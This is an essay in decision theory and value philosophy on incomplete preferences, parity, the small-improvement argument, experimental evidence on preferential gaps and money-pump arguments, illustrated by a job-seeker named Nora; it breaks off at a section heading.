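# Incomplete preferences, parity and manipulation: whether steering someone between options they cannot rank makes them incoherent

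## Preferences, gaps and coherence

Decision theory studies how people should choose, given their beliefs and values. Most of it assumes that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or values them equally. Real people often seem to do neither. Someone may think hard about two job offers without preferring either or valuing them equally. Her preferences are then incomplete, and she has what philosophers call a preferential gap between the two jobs.

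Suppose an adviser now says something that tips her toward one of the jobs, and she takes it. Whether anything has gone wrong in her mind depends partly on whether she was already irrational before the adviser spoke, since on a common view in economics a rational person has no gaps in her preferences. It also depends on what the adviser changed. To settle either question, we first need an exact account of what a gap is and what makes a person's attitudes fit together.

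### The basic relations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's own comparative evaluation of two things. A preference is therefore a state of mind and differs from a choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not adopted this radical proposal. The difference matters when a person has a gap in her preferences. The job-seeker has to take one post or the other, and if taking a post amounted to preferring it, we could not say that she chose without a preference.

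Logicians usually start from weak preference, written $X \succcurlyeq Y$, which means that the person ranks X at least as high as Y. The other relations depend on whether the ranking holds in one direction, in both or in neither:

- She strictly prefers X to Y if $X \succcurlyeq Y$ holds and $Y \succcurlyeq X$ does not.
- She is indifferent between X and Y if both hold.
- She has a preferential gap between X and Y if neither holds.

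The last definition comes from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which gives the example of someone who cannot compare the different qualities of an apple and an orange. Below, "prefers" on its own means "strictly prefers".

Economists often define a person's preferences as rational if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any X and Y, either $X \succcurlyeq Y$ or $Y \succcurlyeq X$, which means they have no gaps. They are transitive if, whenever $X \succcurlyeq Y$ and $Y \succcurlyeq Z$, then $X \succcurlyeq Z$.

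People prefer neither option both when they are indifferent and when they have a gap, but the two cases differ in how they respond to small changes. A sweetening of an option is a version that is slightly better in one respect and otherwise the same, and a souring is a version that is slightly worse in one respect. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs values them equally, so a small raise in either salary makes her prefer that job, but a gap can remain after such an improvement. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes a choice between a career with better pay and the chance to live near family, and another that offers meaningful work. Adding money to the meaningful career need not make a person prefer it, even though she would rather have the extra money.

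Gustafsson makes this resistance to worsening part of the definition of a gap. Two options are in a gap only if the lack of preference between them persists under some worsening of at least one option. If any worsening at all would create a preference, the relation may as well be called indifference. Without some such difference, every indifference of a person with complete preferences could be relabelled as a gap, and her behaviour need not change. *Money-Pump Arguments* adds a more substantial assumption, that in a rational person this resistance is symmetric: if the gap persists when X is made slightly worse, it should also persist under some slight worsening of Y, because the difficulty lies in comparing the options and not in one of them.

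### Nora's two offers

Nora has two job offers, a research post (A) and a hospital post (B). She cares about several things in a job and has not settled how to trade them off. An admissible weighting is a way of making those trade-offs that she has not ruled out, and she has two. The first favors what the research post offers and gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 6. The second favors what the hospital post offers and gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 8. Each extra $1,000 in salary adds 1 to a job's score on either weighting.

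Nora prefers job X to job Y if and only if X scores higher on both weightings. She is indifferent only if the two jobs tie on both weightings.

| Comparison | First weighting | Second weighting | Nora's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10 to 6 | 4 to 8 | gap |
| A with $1,000 more, against B | 11 to 6 | 5 to 8 | gap |
| A against B with $1,000 more | 10 to 7 | 4 to 9 | gap |
| A with $5,000 more, against B | 15 to 6 | 9 to 8 | prefers A |
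| A against B with $5,000 more | 10 to 11 | 4 to 13 | prefers B |

If A's salary rises by $r$ thousand dollars, A leads B by $4 + r$ on the first weighting and by $r - 4$ on the second. The first lead is always positive, but the second is positive only when $r$ is greater than 4, so Nora prefers A only if the raise is more than $4,000. By the same calculation, she prefers B only if its raise is more than $4,000. She therefore has no preference across an $8,000 range, from a $4,000 raise for B to a $4,000 raise for A. For an indifferent person, that range would be a single point.

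In money terms, the scores mean that the research post is worth $4,000 more to Nora than the hospital post on the first weighting and $4,000 less on the second. Her rule does not compare scores across weightings, so A does not rank above B just because its best score is 10 and B's is 8.

Nora's gap is also different from indifference. Let A⁺ be the research post with $1,000 more. She prefers A⁺ to A because it scores higher on both weightings (11 to 10 and 5 to 4). She has no preference between A⁺ and B, or between B and A. If she were indifferent in both of those comparisons, transitivity would make her indifferent between A⁺ and A, and she isn't. Her preferences are transitive because if X outscores Y on both weightings and Y outscores Z on both, then X outscores Z on both, and the same holds for ties on both weightings. So of the two conditions, she violates only completeness.

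### Several weightings in place of one

Nora's rule is a simple case of a standard way to represent incomplete preferences. When preferences are complete and meet some further conditions, we can represent them with one utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. When preferences are incomplete, we use a set of utility functions and count a preference only where they all agree. In Lederman's version, someone prefers one option to another if and only if every function in the set gives the first option greater expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

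*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) traces the idea to a suggestion that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made, but did not develop, in their founding work on game theory. Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness in 1962. The 2021 paper's definition starts from weak preference, where X ranks at least as high as Y when every function in the set gives X at least as high a number. This differs from Nora's rule only when a function gives both options the same number. For example, a raise of exactly $4,000 lifts the research post to 14 and 8, against the hospital's 6 and 8. Nora still has a gap there, but under the paper's definition she would prefer the research post.

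Sets of functions cannot represent every incomplete preference. McCarthy and colleagues note that when the options include gambles and the functions have to be expected utilities, the preferences must satisfy strong independence, which means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. The preferences must also satisfy a continuity condition. McCarthy and colleagues also prove that these conditions do not guarantee that a suitable set exists when the space of options has uncountably many dimensions. These limits do not affect an example with two jobs and two scores.

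It may seem artificial that Nora has just two weightings and nothing in between. But the two can stand for the whole range. Robert Nau makes the point in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) with an example in which two functions must both rank X strictly higher: every mixture of the two then ranks X higher as well. In Nora's case, put a share $t$ of the weight on the first weighting and the rest on the second. The scores become

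$$A: 4 + 6t \qquad B: 8 - 2t$$

Job A scores higher than job B when $t$ is above one half and lower when $t$ is below one half. When $t$ is exactly one half, both jobs score 7.

That tie does not show that Nora is indifferent, because the even split is only one of the many weightings she has not ruled out. If she adopted it, a one-dollar raise would settle her choice, whereas at present a $1,000 raise does not. Averaging would therefore replace her current attitude with a new one.

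Nora still has to take a job. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) discusses people in this position, whose choices reflect competing utility functions and who must pick between options they cannot compare. In one model, the person aims at a weighted average of the functions, with random variation that grows with the difference between how the two functions compare the options. One function favors A by 4 and the other favors B by 4, a difference of 8, which would stay the same if one job or both got the same raise. In another model, the person first rules out every option to which she prefers another available one, then chooses among the rest by a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. Nora would rule out neither job at the first stage, and might then choose based on the view from the office or a remark from an adviser.

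What the set of weightings represents in a person's mind is less clear than the arithmetic. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suggest that a set of utilities may express someone's lack of confidence in her own tastes, perhaps because she has not had time to think them through. That fits some people with two job offers but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences sorts incomplete preferences by how they could be resolved. Sometimes a person has a complete ranking that reflection would uncover. Sometimes she could complete her preferences in several ways, and it is undetermined which she will reach. Sometimes she cannot complete them at all, as with someone unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Nora is closest to the second case, because she could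 settle on either weighting and neither would be one she had held all along. These distinctions concern her attitudes. How the jobs themselves compare in value, and whether they might stand in some further relation such as the one the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity, is a separate question.

### Coherence and good judgement

People can be irrational in two ways, substantively and structurally. Way (2022), in a review of Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, describes substantive rationality as responding correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what the evidence supports or making sensible decisions. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's own attitudes. Staking one's life savings on a horse race is a substantive failing. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Worsnip give an example of a structural failing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Structural Rationality*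 (2023), where someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on a bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike.

Poor judgement and incoherence can each occur without the other. If Nora accepts the hospital post because she has badly overrated the hospital's chances of staying open, her judgement is poor, but her attitudes may still be coherent. If she intends to take the post, believes she must sign by Friday to take it, and has no intention of signing, she is incoherent even if the job is a good one.

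Worsnip offers three marks of a structural judgement, and the judgement that cyclic preferences are faulty has all three. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. First, an observer can find fault with this from the person's mental states alone, without information about the options or the person's evidence. Second, people who disagree deeply about what is worth pursuing, such as a friend devoted to research and a friend devoted to medicine, can still agree that the preferences are faulty. Third, the fault lies in a pattern that is largely independent of content, so it would be the same for jobs, holidays or postage stamps. Kiesewetter and Worsnip add that such faults typically lie in a combination of attitudes, which can include the absence of an attitude. None of the three preferences need be objectionable by itself.

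Some philosophers deny that the structural standard is independent, holding that incoherence is bad only because it guarantees that at least one of the person's attitudes lacks adequate support from reasons. The usual objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality, uses cases where reasons permit an end without requiring it. For example, a person's reasons may allow either going to the supermarket or staying at home. If she intends to go and believes that going requires getting on her bike, but doesn't intend to get on it, each of these can be acceptable on its own, yet the combination is incoherent. One response is that adopting an intention changes what a person has reason to do next. Still, the objection has particular force for someone like Nora. If her reasons permit either job, she can accept the hospital post and fail to intend to sign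 for it without any one of those attitudes being badly supported, and the problem lies in how they combine.

Calling gaps irrational would also be a structural criticism, because an observer can tell from Nora's attitudes that her preferences are incomplete, without knowing which job is better or what she has read about either. Completeness is therefore a candidate for a requirement of structural rationality, alongside transitivity, though whether it is one is disputed. The best-known argument for it is meant to show that people with gaps are open to a money pump, a series of choices that leads them to pay for something they could have kept for free. If gaps are incoherent, Nora's preferences had a structural fault before any adviser spoke, and someone who helps her form a ranking may be correcting it. If gaps are coherent, an adviser may be able to steer her into the hospital post without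 making her attitudes any less coherent. On an account of manipulation based only on coherence, the adviser would not have manipulated her.

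## Why neither option may be better: parity, incomparability, vagueness and ignorance

Nora may have no preference between the two jobs because neither is better than the other, in which case a wiser person in her place would have no preference either. Or one job may be better and she has not worked out which. Philosophers usually approach this question through the small-improvement argument, which starts from the observation that a small raise often doesn't settle a choice like hers.

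### The small-improvement argument

Ronald de Sousa published the first version in 1974, and Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later took it up. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, considers it the best existing argument for incomparability, though she thinks it establishes something else. She holds that every comparison needs a respect, such as goodness as a career, because nothing is simply better than something else. For Nora's jobs, where A⁺ is again the research post with $1,000 more, the argument runs:

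1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A⁺ is better than A.
3. A⁺ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" holds between them.

The last step uses a rule of substitution. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A⁺ would be better than B. We used the same reasoning to distinguish the gap in Nora's preferences from indifference.

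The legal philosopher Donald Regan doubts that anyone can be sure that neither option is better. He suggests that, because very different things are hard to compare, perhaps Nora should conclude only that she does not know how the jobs compare. Chang replies with cases where a person's own judgement has authority. Someone tastes coffee and jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first, but still no better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing.

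A sceptic can accept this about drinks but deny it about careers. Chang therefore adds the example of a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work at length, taken outside opinions, and concluded that neither has shown more talent. The members think they have positive evidence that neither is better, and a sceptic has to explain why careful people would so often make this mistake. This example is weaker than the one about drinks because Chang describes the committee's conclusion as rational, and Regan thinks people cannot rationally reach it.

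Chang also gives a version of the argument that does not depend on judging any particular pair. Suppose that a low enough salary makes the research post worse than the hospital post, that a high enough salary makes it better, and that one dollar can never take it from worse to better. Then at some salary in between, neither job is better. If the jobs were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the research post better and fifty cents less would make it worse. One dollar would then take it from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption, so the jobs are not equally good at that salary.

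Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner objected to the claim that A⁺ is better than A when Chang used a legal career as the example. An extra $1,000 might make something better as a legal career without making it better as a career. If so, the standard of comparison changes partway through the argument. Chang responds by keeping the standard fixed, comparing a career in public interest law with one in corporate law and judging both as legal careers. The objection does not affect Nora's case, since salary counts on both of her weightings.

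If "better" is vague, A⁺ and B may be a borderline case, in which it is neither true nor false that A⁺ is better than B. The premise that A⁺ is not better than B would then not be true.

Someone can accept all three premises and still resist the conclusion. In the version about preferences, the last step needs a principle called PI-transitivity: if someone prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, she prefers X to Z. Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that if we instead assume that preferences are complete, the same three premises imply that Nora is indifferent between A and B and that her preferences violate PI-transitivity. The premises give no reason to keep transitivity and drop completeness. Raleigh has a weak intuition in favor of transitivity, but notes that a study by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter suggests that a significant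 majority of people would violate it in hard cases. Money-pump arguments for transitivity do not obviously settle which to keep either, because they assume completeness.

We can skip this step for Nora because the rule that defines her preferences makes them transitive, but it matters for a real person, whose rule we do not know.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly how much transitivity the argument needs. They treat a small improvement as one of three small changes that can reveal a gap, each of which needs its own condition:

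- With a small improvement, someone prefers A⁺ to A but does not prefer A⁺ to B. Inferring a gap between A and B requires PI-transitivity.
- With a small worsening, A⁻, she prefers A to A⁻ but does not prefer B to A⁻. The inference requires that if she is indifferent between B and A and prefers A to A⁻, she prefers B to A⁻.
- With a neutral change, she is indifferent between A and a variant of it, yet has a preference between the variant and B. The inference requires indifference to be transitive.

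They illustrate a neutral change with a music lover who is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts in Amsterdam. She has no preference between the first concert and a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but she prefers the second concert to the opera because Dylan sang one particular song. If indifference is transitive, she cannot have been indifferent between the first concert and the opera.

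An observer who knows only that someone is in one of these situations cannot rule out that their preferences are complete. Nora's answers would fit a person who prefers A⁺ to A and is indifferent between B and each of them. That person has a best option, since she ranks A⁺ at least as high as the others. But she violates Suzumura consistency, which forbids strictly preferring Y to X when a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y. She ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A⁺, yet prefers A⁺ to A. Van Hees and colleagues prove that in all such cases preferences are incomplete exactly when they are Suzumura consistent. They conclude that small changes may reveal a problem for rational choice only when preferences are complete.

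Part of their reason is that Suzumura consistency rules out money pumps. It does rule out pumps built from weak preferences. But Nora could swap A⁺ for B and then B for A without weakly preferring either option to the other at either step, and Suzumura consistency does not forbid this.

### Four explanations

Suppose people are right when they say that small raises do not settle choices like Nora's. The four main accounts of how the jobs compare have different implications for what happens as the research post's salary rises.

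| Account | How the jobs compare now | As the research salary rises |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equally good, but Nora does not know which | At one exact salary the jobs tie, and any further raise makes the research post better |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that the research post is better | The research post passes through borderline cases before it is clearly better |
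| Incomparability | No positive relation holds between them | Small raises change nothing, but a large one can make the jobs comparable |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good | Small raises leave them on a par, a large one makes the research post better, and they are comparable throughout |

If Nora has no preference within the $8,000 range because she lacks facts about the jobs, more information should shrink that range. For example, if she were unsure how long the hospital will stay open, finding out would shrink it. But her two weightings are different ways of trading off features she may already know about, so more facts about the hospital might not rule out either. A defender of the ignorance account can reply that one weighting is correct and Nora does not know which.

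Chang (2017) answers in *Hard Choices* that knowledge is the wrong standard for deciding what to do. Someone on her way to work can be certain enough that the kitchen lights are off that it would be unreasonable to go back and check. She would need more confidence if she might have left a baby in a hot car. Chang argues that people can likewise be certain enough that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. This helps Nora decide when to stop investigating, but a hidden ranking could still exist.

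The philosopher John Broome explains hard cases by vagueness. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, Nora's jobs may be a borderline case of "better". We can treat each of her weightings as one way of making that word precise. The research post is better on the first weighting and worse on the second, so it is neither true nor false that it is better. But it is true that either one job is better or the two are equally good, because this holds on both weightings. Broome's explanation is therefore compatible with the traditional idea that one option must be better than, worse than or as good as another.

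Broome's argument against incomparability relies on a disputed principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Suppose that at some research salaries it is plainly false that either job is better. As the salary rises, we should reach a blurry zone where it is still false that the hospital post is better, but neither true nor false that the research post is. Broome's principle implies that the research post is better throughout this zone, so the zone is not blurry. A range of plain incomparability therefore cannot have blurry edges. Since the edges do seem blurry, the argument concludes that we should reject the incomparability.

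Chang's main objection to vagueness is that it makes hard choices too easy. According to *Hard Choices*, if it is indeterminate what someone should do, it is always rational to settle the matter arbitrarily. That seems fine for deciding whether to call a man bald, but not for choosing a career. A defender of vagueness could reply that a career choice feels hard because so much depends on it, even if no further fact would settle it.

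Raz, by contrast, holds that the options are incomparable. In his best-known example, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, neither career is better, and slightly improving one would still not make it better than the other. Raz infers that the value of the two careers cannot be compared, but Chang argues that this does not follow. "Better", "worse" and "equally good" are all positive relations, meaning that they describe how two things are related, not just how they aren't. Ruling out these three shows that two things are incomparable only if there is no fourth positive relation that could hold between them.

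### The chaining argument for parity

To show that there is a fourth relation, Chang needs a pair that is comparable even though none of the usual three relations holds. She assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, whom she calls Talentlessi. Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect and otherwise the same.

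Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is more creative. Chang then proposes that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. So Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor who is slightly better than Talentlessi, then with the next one, and eventually with Michelangelo. If that is right, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in a fourth way, which Chang calls being on a par.

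The same reasoning seems to apply to Nora's jobs. If the hospital post paid $5,000 less, it would lose on both weightings, by 10 to 1 and by 4 to 3. Suppose the hospital then restores the money one dollar at a time. By Chang's principle, no single dollar makes the jobs incomparable, so they are still comparable at the original salary.

However, Chang limits her principle to cases where we can balance the merits of one option against those of the other. It fails when comparisons follow a rule of unanimity. Suppose one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If the numbers stand for two people's well-being, (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. Adding one unit for the first person turns the second outcome into (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a small change has made the outcomes comparable.

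Nora's preferences follow a similar rule, with weightings in place of people. At a raise of exactly $4,000 for the research post she has a gap, and one more dollar gives her a preference. If the value of the jobs followed that rule too, the chaining argument would not apply, and the jobs could be incomparable. On the other hand, each weighting balances the merits of the jobs, and Nora lacks a way to balance the weightings. Chang says we have to examine hard cases one by one to see whether her argument applies. It may or may not apply to Nora's case.

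Even when balancing is possible, a long series of small raises may introduce a new kind of value. Chang imagines a legal career whose salary climbs from $82,000 to $515,600, which would bring membership of the upper class as well as more money. Comparability might then fail somewhere in the series, because the later careers have a kind of value that the earlier ones lack. She answers that her argument needs only one case without this problem, and that the comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo is such a case. The changes to Nora's salary also seem too small to cause this problem.

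A more serious worry is that the argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing grains one by one eventually does. Perhaps the line between comparable and incomparable is blurry in the same way. Chang suggests that comparability does not come in degrees the way baldness does, though she does not consider this decisive.

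Her principle is also hard to reconcile with the rest of her view. Since enough extra dollars make one career better than another, and the first few leave the two on a par, some dollar apparently takes them from parity to "better". If one dollar can do that, it is unclear why one dollar can't also make an incomparable pair comparable. Chang defends the principle by arguing that losing comparability would be a more drastic change. Equally good things have a difference in value of zero, whereas incomparable things have no difference in value, not even zero. That gives the principle some support, but someone who already accepts incomparability may not be surprised that such a change happens at a particular point.

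We can't use raises to find out whether Nora's jobs are on a par or incomparable, because on both accounts small raises don't make the research post better and a large one does. The dispute is about whether her choice can be justified. Many philosophers think a justified choice requires comparable options. If they are right, Nora's choice could be justified if the jobs are on a par, but not if they are incomparable.

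### Gaps in value and gaps in preference

All four accounts concern the value of the jobs, whereas the gap in Nora's preferences is a fact about her attitudes, which may not match that value. She might have no preference because she has not thought about what a research career would be like, even though the hospital post is clearly better for her. Or she might firmly prefer the hospital because she has always wanted to work there, even though the two jobs are on a par.

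Some theories analyze value in terms of the preferences a person ought to have. On such a theory, if neither job is better and they are not equally good, Nora may be right to have a gap in her preferences. But people do not always have the preferences they ought to have, so we cannot infer hers from the value of the jobs. We also do not need to know the jobs' value to judge whether her attitudes are coherent. Their value matters more for judging what an adviser does to her. An adviser who steers her toward research leads her to a worse job if the hospital post is better, but not if the jobs are on a par.

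Vagueness can also affect preferences themselves. Johan Gustafsson, who wrote *Money-Pump Arguments*, distinguishes incomplete preferences from preferences that are complete but indeterminate. If Nora's preferences are incomplete, she definitely neither prefers one of the jobs nor is indifferent between them. If they are complete but indeterminate, she either prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent, but it is not settled which. She might sound the same in conversation in both cases.

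The two cases come apart when Nora trades one job for another. Suppose she holds A⁺, the research post with $1,000 more, and swaps it for B and then B for A. She ends up with the same research post for $1,000 less. The two weightings score the swaps as follows:

| Swap | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺ for B | 11 to 6, a loss | 5 to 8, a gain |
| B for A | 6 to 10, a gain | 4 points lost, from 8 to 4 |

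If her preferences are indeterminate, and the weightings are the ways of making them precise, then one of the swaps goes against her preferences on either weighting. So she has definitely made a trade she preferred not to make, although it is not settled which one. If her preferences are incomplete, neither swap goes against any preference she has, because she has a gap at each step. Anyone who criticizes her for losing the $1,000 therefore has to explain what she did wrong. If her preferences are indeterminate, they can answer that she traded against her preferences, without giving up completeness.

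### How a gap shows in behavior

A single choice cannot reveal a gap, because Nora has to take a job whether or not she prefers it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used small improvements to tell preference from indifference. An indifferent person should switch when the option she did not choose gets slightly better. But someone with a gap may stay with her first choice, and so look as if she prefers it. A pair of choices is better evidence. If she takes A over a slightly improved B one day, and B over a slightly improved A the next, no stable set of complete and transitive preferences can explain both. She might have changed her mind, though, so experimenters have looked for other methods.

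One method is to let people say that they do not know how they rank two options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people online to compare pairs of simple gambles. Each gamble paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day on a future date was a verb and another amount if it was not. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say that they did not know. In a separate part of the experiment, they had to pick one of the two.

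To encourage careful answers, Nielsen and Rigotti used them to estimate each person's preferences, then paid the person according to what the estimate predicted for a question they had not faced. "I don't know" answers did not enter the estimate. About 39% of participants gave that answer at least once, but it made up only about 3% of all answers.

Participants seem to have distinguished gaps from indifference. When a gamble appeared opposite itself, 93% ranked the two exactly the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. They also tended to report indifference between similar gambles and gaps between dissimilar ones. For example, when one gamble paid $14 or $2, the average distance between the two gambles' payoffs was 5.96 for reports of indifference and 9.20 for reports of a gap. In another test, 200 new participants saw some payoffs that were unknown or written as confusing sums,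 and 76% said at least once that they did not know.

The evidence has weak points. Exact ties should be rarer than gaps, yet people reported indifference more often than they answered "I don't know". "I don't know" answers took longest on average, at 10.5 seconds against 8.8 for a preference, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Nielsen and Rigotti also used gambles that paid more or less than the original to check whether these answers fitted theories of incomplete preferences. Most did, but reports of indifference fitted just as well, so this check does not distinguish the two kinds of answer. They offer four kinds of evidence for the distinction, but these do not include the sweetening test, which checks whether people still answer "I don't know" after a small improvement to one gamble.

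Nielsen and Rigotti also tested whether the gaps came from uncertainty about the word of the day. When they told about 300 new participants the exact odds, 37% still said at least once that they did not know, almost the same share as before. This is evidence against ignorance of the odds as the explanation, but people may still have been ignorant of their own tastes, or may have had no settled taste to know about.

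Another method is to let people pay a small amount to put off choosing. An indifferent person has little reason to pay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used this design with gambles and concluded that preferences are significantly incomplete. However, people who do have a preference might also pay because they like to keep their options open.

Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues applied the idea to headsets. Some participants had to choose one, while others could pay to defer until the end of the experiment, and Nielsen and Rigotti report that 35% did so. Those who could defer also chose more consistently. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes et al., 2022) reports that a model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of the people who deferred better than the standard model of rational choice did. They departed from the standard model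 mainly by sometimes putting off a choice, rather than by making conflicting choices.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, looked for choices that complete preferences could not explain. In their first experiment, about half of the participants made choices that conflicted with a family of standard models. These models assume both completeness and Certainty Independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, does not change how they rank. The choices could mean either that preferences were incomplete or that Certainty Independence was false, so a second experiment tested these explanations against each other. About half of the participants fitted a model of incomplete preferences, and Cettolin and Riedl argue that mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference do not explain the pattern.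 A liking for randomizing seems to explain other participants' choices better. *Difficult Decisions* sets limits on what very general kinds of complete preferences can explain. It also finds choices outside those limits, and finds that people who make them tend to randomize deliberately.

The most disputed evidence comes from people who reverse their choices. Nielsen and Rigotti found that participants who had reported strictly preferring one gamble picked the other 14% of the time when they had to choose. If every such reversal reflects a gap in preferences, 98% of participants had at least one gap. In support of that reading, reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people most often said they did not know, with correlations of about 0.8. But hard comparisons might produce both reversals and "don't know" answers even if everyone had complete preferences and sometimes made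 mistakes. The 39% who said they did not know are better evidence of gaps than the 98% figure based on reversals.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) suggest in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* that some reversals may instead come from people learning what they like, and others from people who are indifferent and pick differently each time. They gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 choices among gambles five times, without feedback, and let them avoid choosing at a small expected cost, which they rarely did. By the last round, 57.5% chose as if they had complete and transitive strict preferences, nearly twice the share in the first round. Allowing for indifference, about a quarter were consistent with complete preferences across all 75 decisions, and about half of those revealed at least one indifference between different gambles.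 Indifference is a less natural explanation of Nielsen and Rigotti's reversals, because their participants could have ranked the two gambles exactly the same and did not, but learning could still explain them.

People also have incomplete preferences about things that matter more than small gambles. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) reports a survey of 2,050 Dutch adults about income, health and social relations. Burone and Decancq looked for the income that, combined with perfect health and social relations, would be neither better nor worse for a person than her actual life. This is a single figure if her preferences are complete but a range if they are incomplete, much like the range of salaries over which Nora has no preference. About 26% of respondents said they could not rank their own life against some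 alternative. These answers tended to take longer, which suggests that respondents found the comparison difficult and were not just careless, though Burone and Decancq do not claim to know whether the cause is unfamiliar trade-offs, unfinished preferences or values that cannot be compared.

How an analyst fills such gaps can greatly change who counts as worst off. If researchers use the bottom of each person's range to identify the worst-off tenth of the population, only 42% of that group remain in it when they use the top instead. Two thirds of the group identified from the bottom of the range had answered "don't know", and they tend to have higher incomes.

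*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, finds incomplete and intransitive preferences together in its data, while most theories give up only completeness or only transitivity. If the same people violate both conditions, we cannot assume transitivity when we use small improvements to infer that their preferences are incomplete.

Some violations of transitivity may arise because people are forced to choose. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 4.0% of choices violated transitivity when participants had to pick a gamble, against 1.7% of strict preferences when they could also report that they were indifferent or could not rank the gambles. The second figure rises to 3.3% if we count violations that involve indifference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes the same problem in moral choices. In one interview study, a participant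 had to decide whether a kidney should go to someone with one dependent who would live 10 more years, or to someone with no dependents who would live 20 more. People often hesitate over such questions or report low confidence in their answers, but their recorded choices look the same as firm preferences.

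## The money-pump argument against incomplete preferences

The experiments suggest that many people have preferential gaps, but people also make mistakes, so the gaps could still be irrational. Defenders of completeness argue that the gaps are irrational by describing a money pump that works on someone with a gap and blaming the gap for her loss.

### What a money pump has to show

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first money-pump example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In the version that opens *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. A professor prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays a lot more. But she prefers the associate post to the assistant one, and the full post to the associate one, because in each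 case the preferred post is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. She starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 each time she swaps to a post she prefers. After three swaps she has the full professorship again and is $60 poorer.

The professor would do better if she looked ahead. Suppose she knows that the dean will make only these three offers and will stop if she refuses one. She can then reason backward from the last offer (backward induction). At the last offer she would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the second offer would leave her with the full professorship and $60 less. She would rather keep the assistant post, so she refuses the second offer. She isn't exploited, because she prefers having the assistant post and $20 less to what she started with.

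Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the original example. A convincing money pump has to work on someone who knows the whole series of offers in advance and whose preferences stay the same throughout, because otherwise her loss might come from ignorance. Suppose a broker who knows that the hospital is about to close persuades Nora to swap the research post for the hospital post, then sells the research post back to her for $1,000. She loses money because the broker knew more than she did, which need not mean she is irrational.

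Even with foresight, the professor loses money if the dean asks for payment first. He offers to let her keep the full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post in exchange, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She knows she would accept the assistant post if it were offered, so she would accept the associate post before then, since she prefers it to the assistant post. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with the associate post. She prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $20, so she pays immediately to keep a job she already has.

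Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) use this kind of series in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* to answer a worry about backward induction, which normally assumes that a person would still act rationally, and trust herself to do so, even after making an irrational choice. In the dean's new series, we need to assume that she would act rationally and trust herself to do so only at points she can reach without making an irrational choice.

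Gustafsson uses two principles to get from the loss to a verdict on someone's preferences. The Principle of Unexploitability forbids knowingly giving up money or anything else you care about, however little, for something you could have kept by walking away from every offer. Under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences that would force someone to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. The idea is that whether you are rational should not depend on the situation you happen to be in, so Nora can't defend her preferences by pointing out that she will probably never meet an exploiter.

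### A loss that Nora can avoid

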